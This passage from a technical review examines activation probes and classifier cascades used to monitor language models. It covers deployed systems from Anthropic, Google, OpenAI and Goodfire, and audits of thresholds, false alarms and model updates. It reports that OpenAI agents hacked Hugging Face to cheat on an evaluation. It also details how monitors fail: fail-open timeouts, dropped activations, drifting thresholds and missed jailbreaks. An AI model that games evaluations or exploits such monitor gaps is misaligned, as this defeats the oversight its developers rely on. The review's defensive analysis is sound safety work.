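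If a probe's scores shift in the same way, a threshold set on text will give the wrong false positive rate on images. Suppose the scores of harmless text requests are normally distributed with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of −0.67 flags 1% of them. If adding an image raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags about 9% of harmless requests. The AUROC on images is unchanged if the harmful scores rise by the same amount, so a transfer test that reports only AUROC would not reveal the problem. The operator therefore needs a separate sample of harmless examples to set the threshold for each modality.

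## Reports from systems in live use

Live traffic, unlike a test set, has no labels showing which exchanges are harmful, so an operator can count how many exchanges a monitor flags but not how many of those flags are correct. Companies' accounts of their monitors also mix counts from real traffic with targets and statements of intent. Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, for the system described in Constitutional Classifiers++. The company built this system to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

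### Anthropic's probe and classifier

A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its reply, using activations from all the model's layers joined into one vector. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens. In live use they switched to a moving average, which stores only one number between tokens.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The final decision uses both scores:

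final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are the scores before the sigmoid, so they can be negative. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. A probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −2 give 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, so the system refuses even though the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange. With a probe score of 1, the total would be −0.35 and the reply would continue.

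The probe's output still counts in the second stage because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested both on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and a weighted average of the two did much better than either. The researchers chose the weights using the same exchanges, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

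The live figures come from a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic but its results don't affect users. It covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged for refusal. If the probe alone had triggered refusals at that threshold, it would have refused about one exchange in 18.

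### What the refusal rate counts

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all queries that the system would refuse, including any that deserved refusal. Wrongful refusals can't exceed total refusals, so at most 500 in every million queries would be harmless ones that the system refused.

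The summary also reports this as an 87% drop from the original Constitutional Classifiers, which had a rate of 0.38%. Much of that drop did not come from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a more recent system with the older design, which uses separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, and it flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system reduced refusals by about a third compared with that one.

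The average refusal rate across all traffic can also hide higher rates for some users. In the laboratory comparison, the researchers set the probe and the classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. At that setting, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Working chemists and biologists may therefore be refused more often than the 0.05% average, although the second stage should correct some of the probe's mistakes.

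### The 40-fold and 5.4-fold savings

Two versions of the Constitutional Classifiers++ abstract give different headline figures because they describe different systems. The ICLR conference version reports a 5.4-fold saving in computation and a 0.036% refusal rate for a cascade of two text classifiers with no probe. Cunningham and colleagues present probes in that version only as a further experiment. The other version reports a 40-fold saving and a 0.05% refusal rate for the system that starts with a probe. Both savings are relative to a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

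| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Production traffic flagged | High-risk attacks found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

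Replacing the first text classifier with a probe cut the cascade's compute to about an eighth, but it also raised the share of traffic flagged from 0.036% to 0.050%, or 140 more refusals per million queries. Anthropic evidently considered this a good trade, and it may well be one.

The eightfold saving in compute follows from the cascade formula, C₁ + f × C₂. Suppose the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the text-only cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives 7.8. Nearly all the saving comes from no longer running a language model on every exchange, and the rest comes from escalating fewer exchanges.

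Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. The month-long trial used a different model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage on a smaller model, because the classifier would need the same amount of computation while the model would need less.

### A month of traffic and 1,736 hours of attacks

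Traffic figures measure how much a monitor disrupts ordinary users. Anthropic also paid people to try to get past its monitor, to test whether it stops attackers. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions that scored at least half as high as those from a model without safeguards. The attackers found one such attack, after 30 hours of work.

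Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.005 high-risk attacks per thousand attempts, the lowest of any system they tested, but this rests on a single attack. If the system were as vulnerable as the text-only cascade, attackers making 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the older design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which is generous because attackers learn from their failures. The result is good evidence that the cheaper system isn't much worse than the others, but only weak evidence that it is better.

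The rounds of testing also differed in which Claude models the systems protected, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments before testing the text-only cascade.

Anthropic also says in its summary that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works across many questions. This is true if such an attack must draw answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, since no attack did so. But a footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, and the one high-risk attack seems to meet that definition.

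The text-only cascade shows why such results should be read with caution. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions, but expert attackers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Google's statement about Gemini

Kramár and colleagues report that their research informed misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. This shows that a second large developer considers probes good enough to run on its public products. The paper's error rates come from test sets, so they don't establish how well the probes work in live use. A deployed probe may use a different threshold, and its effect on users depends on what happens after an alarm.

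Readers can't fill the gap with Anthropic's figures either, because the two companies' cascades differ in several ways. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, which reviews both, notes that Anthropic's probe reads every layer and evaluates the request and reply together, while Google's reads one middle layer and evaluates only the request. Google also worked on the harder subject, cyberattacks, where known jailbreaks still got past every method more than 1% of the time. Both companies were looking for misuse by people, so neither result shows whether a probe would detect a model that misbehaves on its own.

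### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI uses probes to watch for misbehaviour by its models. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, describes a wider monitoring system.

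Activation probes score every token a model generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, and each stage uses more computation than the last. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI's October account numbers these stages, starting with the probes (layer 0) and a model-based reviewer (layer 1). An investigative agent and then an automated investigation follow before any case reaches a person.

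OpenAI reports that by August it required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever Astra, a more capable model, used tools. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

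The time to an alert, by contrast, is a target of 30 minutes after OpenAI's monitoring system surfaces a concern. The teams then have 30 minutes to investigate, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble even if everyone met their deadlines. A response within an hour is fast enough to stop a slow attack on a company's network, but an agent can delete files or copy data in seconds, and only a monitor that blocks such actions would prevent that.

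OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely between kinds of work. Anthropic's estimate was 1%. Because the probes use so little computation, the later stages presumably account for most of the gap. Anthropic's second stage gives each exchange one score, while OpenAI's investigators work through long records of what an agent did. Starting a cascade with a probe keeps total computation low only if the later stages also use little computation or rarely run.

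None of this describes what happens to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. The October account mainly covers internal traffic and treats outside use of Astra separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also distinguishes monitoring models inside the company from protections against misuse and misalignment at scale in public products.

### Monitors from an outside company

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools to other companies, said in September 2026 that its probes could detect reward hacking in real time and "at scale". In October it introduced monitors for the open-weight model Kimi K3 that build on those probes. Any performance figures for these monitors are the company's own. The high rates of cheating Goodfire reported came from agents working on benchmarks, so they don't indicate how often customers' agents cheat or how many of the monitors' alarms would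 be right.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes an earlier project, in which probes detect personal information for AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The probes read features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. The two companies report that these probes transferred from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did, and that they performed about as well as language models acting as judges, at far lower cost.

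Transfer from synthetic to real data matters here because a company may be unable or unwilling to train a monitor on its customers' personal details. The finding also complicates Tillman and Mossing's result that sparse-feature probes transferred worse than raw-activation probes from English to other languages. Which kind of probe transfers better may depend on how the new data differ from the training data. Personal information is much easier to monitor for than deception, because people can usually agree on whether a message contains a phone number.

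### How a probe runs inside a serving engine

A live probe has to read the right activation for the right user, millions of times a day. This is difficult because serving engines process many users' requests together. In one step, the engine may handle part of one person's long prompt and the next token of forty other people's replies, all as rows of a single table of numbers. The rows change at every step as requests start and finish, so Undercurrent, the open-source library by Khatri, works out at each step which request and token every row belongs to.

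Getting the correct activation can also be hard. In vLLM, a popular serving engine, Llama models delay adding a layer's output to the residual stream. A program that copies only the first set of numbers a layer returns will therefore get only part of the activation the probe was trained on. The probe would still produce scores, but they would be wrong, and no error message would appear. To guard against this, Khatri runs small models in both vLLM and a slower research library and checks that the activations match to within 0.1%.

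An inline probe in Undercurrent can have a time limit. If the probe doesn't finish in time, a system that fails open lets the reply continue unchecked, and one that fails closed stops it.

If a software fault stops a probe from working on 0.1% of exchanges, it affects 1,000 in every million. A system that fails open leaves those exchanges unchecked, and an attacker who could cause failures could exploit this. A system that fails closed blocks all 1,000 replies, twice as many as Anthropic's whole cascade flagged for refusal. In that case, software faults would affect users more than the monitor's accuracy does, even at a rate an engineer might consider small.

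Time limits also affect unrelated requests, because in vLLM, waiting for one slow probe delays every request in the same batch. To limit these delays, Undercurrent removes the time limit after five consecutive failures (the default), records a warning and flags the problem for the operator. This seems an odd remedy for a probe that has hung completely, because as Khatri describes it, the engine then waits as long as the probe takes.

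An asynchronous probe avoids such delays, but its queue of activations can fill up. Khatri tested this with GPT-2, a small, old language model, and a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. The probe had 1,008 activations to score.

| When the queue is full | Activations scored | Activations lost | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 529 | No slowdown |
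| Discard the newest | 503 | 505 | No slowdown |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 0 | Output speed fell by 53% |

Both ways of discarding activations lost about half the evidence. Discarding the oldest could make the probe miss harm near the start of a reply, and discarding the newest could make it miss harm near the end. The library counts every loss. An operator who reports a flag rate without that count may be reporting on traffic that the probe only partly processed.

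With faster probes, Khatri found no slowdown beyond ordinary variation, but the tests ran on a laptop without a graphics processor. A server generates tokens much faster, so the same probe would take up a larger share of the time. The integration with vLLM is still experimental, and Khatri has tested it with only one model worker, whereas large models usually run across several processors. Alfano and colleagues' measurements on graphics processors are a better guide to the slowdown in practice.

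### Images, sound and video in live products

None of the figures these companies report from live use measures agreement between modalities. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the request and the reply together and makes a single judgement about the exchange. It is not a consistency check, because it doesn't compare two versions of the same request.

A different safeguard is to screen each modality separately, for example with one classifier for an uploaded picture, another for the user's words and a third for the transcript of a spoken reply. This can catch a picture that is harmful by itself, but it can miss a request in which the picture and the words are each harmless but dangerous in combination. It also can't show whether the model would have answered differently if the picture's content had been given as text.

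Compute is one obstacle to comparing modalities on live traffic, because each check means running the model again. An operator who limited the extra compute to 1%, about what Anthropic estimates for its whole cascade, could check only one request in 100. If 100 requests in a million produced a dangerous disagreement, random checks at that rate would find one of them on average.

An operator could instead check only the requests that a probe flags. If the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's did, the checks would add about 5.5% to the computation, but they would never run on a request that the probe cleared. This might work for misuse, where a probe can detect the subject of a request, but less well for misread charts and tables, which show no signs of misuse.

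### The cases nobody counts

A flag rate combines correct and false alarms. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, then

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate.

An operator usually knows only the left-hand side, and very different monitors can produce the same result. For example, all three situations below would give the 0.05% that Anthropic reported, which is 500 flags in a million exchanges.

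| Harmful exchanges | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 490 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 450 | 1,550 | 50 | 22.5% |

Reading the 500 flagged exchanges would distinguish the third situation from the other two, because most alarms in the third are real. It would also show how many harmful exchanges the monitor caught. To find out how many it missed, someone would have to read exchanges it did not flag.

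This takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. If reviewers read n randomly chosen exchanges and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n. After 10,000 exchanges, the limit is 0.03%, which could still mean up to 300 missed cases in a million. To rule out the 90 misses in the second situation, they would have to read about 33,000 exchanges and recognise every harmful one.

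A cascade makes some missed harmful exchanges easier to find. In Anthropic's trial, about 54,500 of every million exchanges exceeded the probe's threshold but did not end in a refusal. This group contains every harmful exchange that the second stage wrongly cleared, so sampling from it should find more of them for the same effort. The 94.5% of traffic that only the probe judged would still need its own sample.

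OpenAI says it evaluates its monitoring by testing the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic and having people attack the system. Each method covers part of the problem. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only what somebody noticed. Simulated attacks include only what their designers thought of. An audit can find surprises in real traffic if the auditor recognises them.

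A shadow deployment also can't show how users will react to the monitor, because they don't know it exists. Once refusals take effect, some users will give up and others will reword their requests, including harmless users who think they were misunderstood. The monitor could therefore flag a different share of traffic in its first month of real refusals than in the trial, even with the same monitor and the same users.

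## Audits of false alarms, changed conditions and model updates

Researchers run monitors on labelled cases to count the misses and false alarms that would go unnoticed in live traffic. They reproduce the limits an operator would face by fixing the threshold in advance, allowing few false alarms, and testing on data or models that differ from those used in training.

### Four settings with thresholds fixed in advance

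In October 2026, Gao audited monitors in four settings.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | Whether a message is high-stakes | One message |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse, before it writes anything | One request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out | One task, tried ten times |
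| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent using customer-management software will fail its task | One task template |

The high-stakes messages come from McKenzie and colleagues' study. Gao set each threshold on separate harmless cases before the test, so that the false positive rate would be at most 5% with 95% confidence. Gao then repeated this with a 10% limit. A monitor counted as a usable alarm only if it also caught at least 80% of the bad cases at both limits.

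False alarms add up over repeated attempts, so Gao counted them per task. In AgentDojo, a task counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts triggered an alarm. Of the 82 test tasks, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts and counted among both the harmless and the bad cases.

Each probe was compared with a baseline monitor that received the same text at the same moment. For high-stakes messages, the baseline was a simple classifier based on words. In the other settings, it also used predictions from a language model with 14 billion parameters. A third monitor combined the baseline with the probe.

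| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | Actual false positives, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit | Actual false positives, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| High-stakes, probe | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| High-stakes, both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
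| Refusals, probe | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Refusals, both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, probe | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, both | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |

No monitor reached 80% recall at either limit. In the first two settings, the combined monitors ranked cases very well, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but caught only 64% and 72% of the bad cases at the 5% limit. Adding activations still helped a good deal in those settings, but it didn't help at all in AgentDojo.

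The most striking failure was a secondary AgentDojo probe that averaged the activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.922, the highest in that setting, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 bad cases. The AUROC is based on single attempts and the recall on whole tasks, so they don't measure quite the same thing. Still, an operator who read only the AUROC would have expected a much better alarm.

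### Three ways for a good score to fail

Gao separates three causes of failure, which call for different remedies.

**Support** means having enough harmless cases to set a threshold. ST-WebAgentBench had 23, fewer than the 29 needed to limit the false positive rate to 10% or the 59 needed for 5%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.874. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would be misleading, since a monitor that is switched off has the same rate.

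**Separation** means that bad cases score clearly above the highest-scoring harmless ones. The refusal setting had enough harmless cases for calibration, at 372. When Gao dropped the 95% guarantee and aimed for a 5% false positive rate, the probe's recall rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so the main problem was overlap between the scores of bad and harmless cases. The cause is less clear in the high-stakes setting. With only 69 calibration cases, the 5% threshold had to be the highest harmless score, and the combined monitor's actual false positive rate was 0.7%. A larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold, which would have caught more bad cases.

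**Transport** means the threshold still works on new cases. In AgentDojo, the probe's 10% threshold flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the other two monitors flagged 15. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The tasks must have differed in some way that affected the scores, and a larger calibration set of the same kind would not have fixed this.

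Improving AUROC doesn't necessarily fix any of these problems. Gao retrained the refusal monitor specifically for low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was only exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A version designed for the 5% limit reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

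At the 5% limit, both of the AgentDojo text monitor's false alarms came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat program. Its false positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. All the correct alarms also came from Slack tasks, so the monitors gave no protection on other tasks.

Gao planned only two of the audit's tests, AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, before collecting the data, and both used one layer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo covered a single type of attack and produced 38 bad cases instead of the planned 40. The results also depend on the choice of ten attempts per task. Counting only the first attempt raises the text monitor's recall at the 5% limit from 5.3% to 35.7%, though with just 14 bad cases. The audit shows how a probe with a good score can fail as an alarm, but it isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

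### Probes that learn what a dataset looks like

A threshold may fail on new data because the probe has learned superficial features of its training examples. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes that detect harmful requests. Each probe learned from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, and was over 98% accurate on unseen examples from the same collections.

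Accuracy fell sharply on other collections. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two widely used test sets. The same kind of probe on the larger 70-billion-parameter version caught only 13% and 17%. On the original collections, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, which suggests that those collections were easy to tell apart by wording alone, without detecting harm.

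To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests to change their structure, the probes flagged at most 17% in the tests reported. The probes were apparently responding largely to the structure of the requests.

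Certain words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. These prompts are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

Wang and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Each probe had only two collections to learn from, so any consistent difference between them was enough to classify the training examples correctly. The researchers report that the models themselves, when asked directly, classified at least 96% of the original prompts correctly. The models evidently had useful information that the probes missed, though the researchers don't report how the models classified the harmless rewrites.

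### What more varied training data achieves

More varied data should make such shortcuts less useful. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets with 105,000 examples of harmful requests, attacks and ordinary text. To simulate unfamiliar traffic, Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Performance fell far less than in Wang and colleagues' tests, though the measures differ. The probe still wrongly ranked about 9 in 100 pairs of harmful and harmless examples on the left-out datasets, compared with fewer than 1 in 200 under ordinary cross-validation. Across four models, the AUROC was between 8 and 16.5 points lower on the left-out datasets.

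Fomin also trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset:

r = the smallest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 0.8 with all the data and 0.1 without a collection of emails, r is at most 0.125. The feature may have helped the probe recognise emails, which were all harmless, rather than attacks. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify a dataset, failed to close the gap. However, the shortcuts may not be the cause of the gap, as David and Fomin (2026) say in *Prompted to Discriminate* that the earlier analysis found no causal link between them.

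David and Fomin tried prompted probing instead, adding a short instruction to classify the request. They added it to a temporary copy of the model's saved state, so it didn't affect the reply.

On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already very accurate. Asking for a meaningless choice between "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", while adding an unrelated fact did nothing on Llama. The improvement therefore doesn't come from putting words about attacks into the prompt. Only the ranking improved, so an operator would still have to set a new threshold. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

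### Legitimate work on dangerous subjects

A probe that has learned to recognise a subject will raise false alarms for people who work on that subject. A security analyst studying malicious software in an authorised investigation may use much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on pairs of requests like these, one harmful and one legitimate, matched for topic and phrasing.

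The probes on five models were trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests. Their AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

The same probes with the same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest. This result shows that a probe can avoid false alarms on misleading words like "kill", but not that people with legitimate reasons to discuss malware could use the service.

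Some of the false blocking came from the threshold, which Schwarz had set to catch about 95% of ordinary harmful requests, with no limit on false alarms. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs helped, but the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and legitimate ones blocked) was still 23% to 33%. Within a pair, the probe usually gave the harmful request the higher score. But a legitimate request about one subject could easily outscore a harmful request about another, so no single threshold worked well.

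Training on matched pairs largely solved the problem. New probes on three of the models had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, and probes trained on the 70 pairs had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets. The activations therefore contained the distinction, and probes can learn more than superficial patterns.

Classifiers that counted words or short strings of letters also reached about 0.955 on the 70 pairs when trained on matched examples, and adding activations to text classifiers did not measurably improve them. The high scores are mostly due to the better training data. Language models wrote all the pairs to fixed criteria, so real requests, which often give no reason, may be harder to classify. No monitor can determine from the request alone whether someone who claims to be authorised really is.

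### Thresholds set on tidy prompts

A probe that has learned the right distinction still needs a threshold that suits its users' prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of neatly written instructions. They then measured the false positive rate on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real chatbot users. They also tested the detectors on twelve families of published jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

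The results for a linear probe are below. The recall figures are averages over the twelve families.

| Model | False positives on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, 5% threshold from real prompts | Recall, 1% threshold from real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
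| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the true rate up to about 9%, but not to these levels. The probe's harmless training examples also included Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts got unusually low scores. This made the threshold too low for anyone who writes differently.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate close to 5%, but recall fell sharply because much of the earlier recall had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind. At a 1% false positive rate, no detector that used a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

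These averages hide large differences between attacks. At the 5% setting, the linear probe on Llama-2 caught only 0.2% of the attacks in one family, despite an AUROC of 0.882 on that family. A much simpler check, which measures how improbable the wording is, caught every attack in that family on three of the four models but did poorly on attacks written in fluent prose.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches when the scores for one family of attacks lie close together. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, caught 11% of the same attacks on Llama-2 at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

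Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector can improve recall for that attack but reduce it for others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored harmful examples with examples resembling the missed family, and reset the threshold each time. On Llama-3, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall for the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average recall for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who retrains a detector after an incident therefore needs to retest it on every kind of attack.

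All of these attacks were already public, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors. Users or monitored models that try to evade a probe can lower its recall further.

### Fine-tuning damages probes more than quantisation

Developers change their models often. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, published in June 2026, tests what happens when a model is updated but its probe stays the same. The study covers four kinds of probe and twelve kinds of update on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Combining these with different layers and repeated training runs gave 2,520 comparisons.

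Quantisation lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of comparisons, and no probe fell below 0.70, the study's cutoff for a usable probe. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters caused a drop of at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons, whether or not the adapter was merged into the model's weights. Fine-tuning an adapter on a quantised model had the highest rate, at 54%. With each kind of fine-tuning, about 14% of the probes fell below 0.70.

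The damage also depended on what the probe was looking for.

| What the probe detects | Comparisons where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median recall lost at 1% false positives | Median recall lost at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 6.7 points | 13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 10.0 points | 8.7 points |
| High-stakes requests | 21.0% | 11.7 points | 6.9 points |
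| Requests that call for refusal | 7.9% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |

The medians include the quantised models, so the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain why the probes for personal information degraded most. But fine-tuning on refusals did little harm to the refusal probes, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

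An operator can partly predict which probes will fail after an update. In the study, a model was trained to rank probes using facts available before the update, such as the layer, the type of update and how well the probe separated the two classes. For a type of update missing from the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For an unfamiliar language model, the advantage was only 0.03. These predictions can help an operator decide which probes to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

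The information usually survived the update. A new probe trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The study also describes a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix A that converts the new activations into the old kind, and applies the original probe to the result:

score = h(A · new activation)

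where h is the original probe. This repaired all 111 of the damaged probes in a test of 216. The definition of a repair was generous, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. In practice, many recovered almost completely. The AUROC for personal information, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

### Updates that move the threshold

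A model update can sharply raise the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while barely changing the AUROC. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds at a 1% false positive rate and applied them to later versions of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. After one update to Mistral-7B, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

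Another Mistral update had the opposite effect. The probe became too lenient, and its recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, although its AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure would be harder to notice than a rise in false alarms, because users complain about false alarms and here the operator would see only fewer of them.

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. None of the 18 would have counted as a failure under the AUROC criteria from the June study. Nine of the ten increases came from updates to base models. Most of those updates turned a base model into a chat model, which an operator would rarely do while a monitor is in use. Among the eight updates to models already trained to follow instructions, the rate more than doubled in one and fell by more than half in another. The two groups also differed in how the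 models received their prompts, so the type of update may not explain why large increases were more common among base models.

Users whose harmless requests sound dangerous can face the largest increase in false alarms. After the first Mistral update, a probe at one middle layer flagged 48.0% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 5.3% before it. Fine-tuning a model to be safer can also raise its monitor's false positive rate. After 25 steps of training on safety data, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of training on general instructions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

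To explain these changes, Shire and Kim looked at the average and the spread of the harmless scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the false positive rate is

Q((T − μ) / σ)

where T is the threshold, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, and Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution more than z standard deviations above its mean. Suppose μ is 0 and σ is 1 before the update, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless requests. If the update raises μ to 0.5 and σ to 1.3, the same threshold flags about 8%. The change in the mean alone would have raised the rate to only 3.4%.

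After an update, an operator can run this check on stored harmless prompts, without new labels. In tests at many layers, it detected 92% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC detected 2% of those changes. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well as the formula.

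### Resetting the threshold

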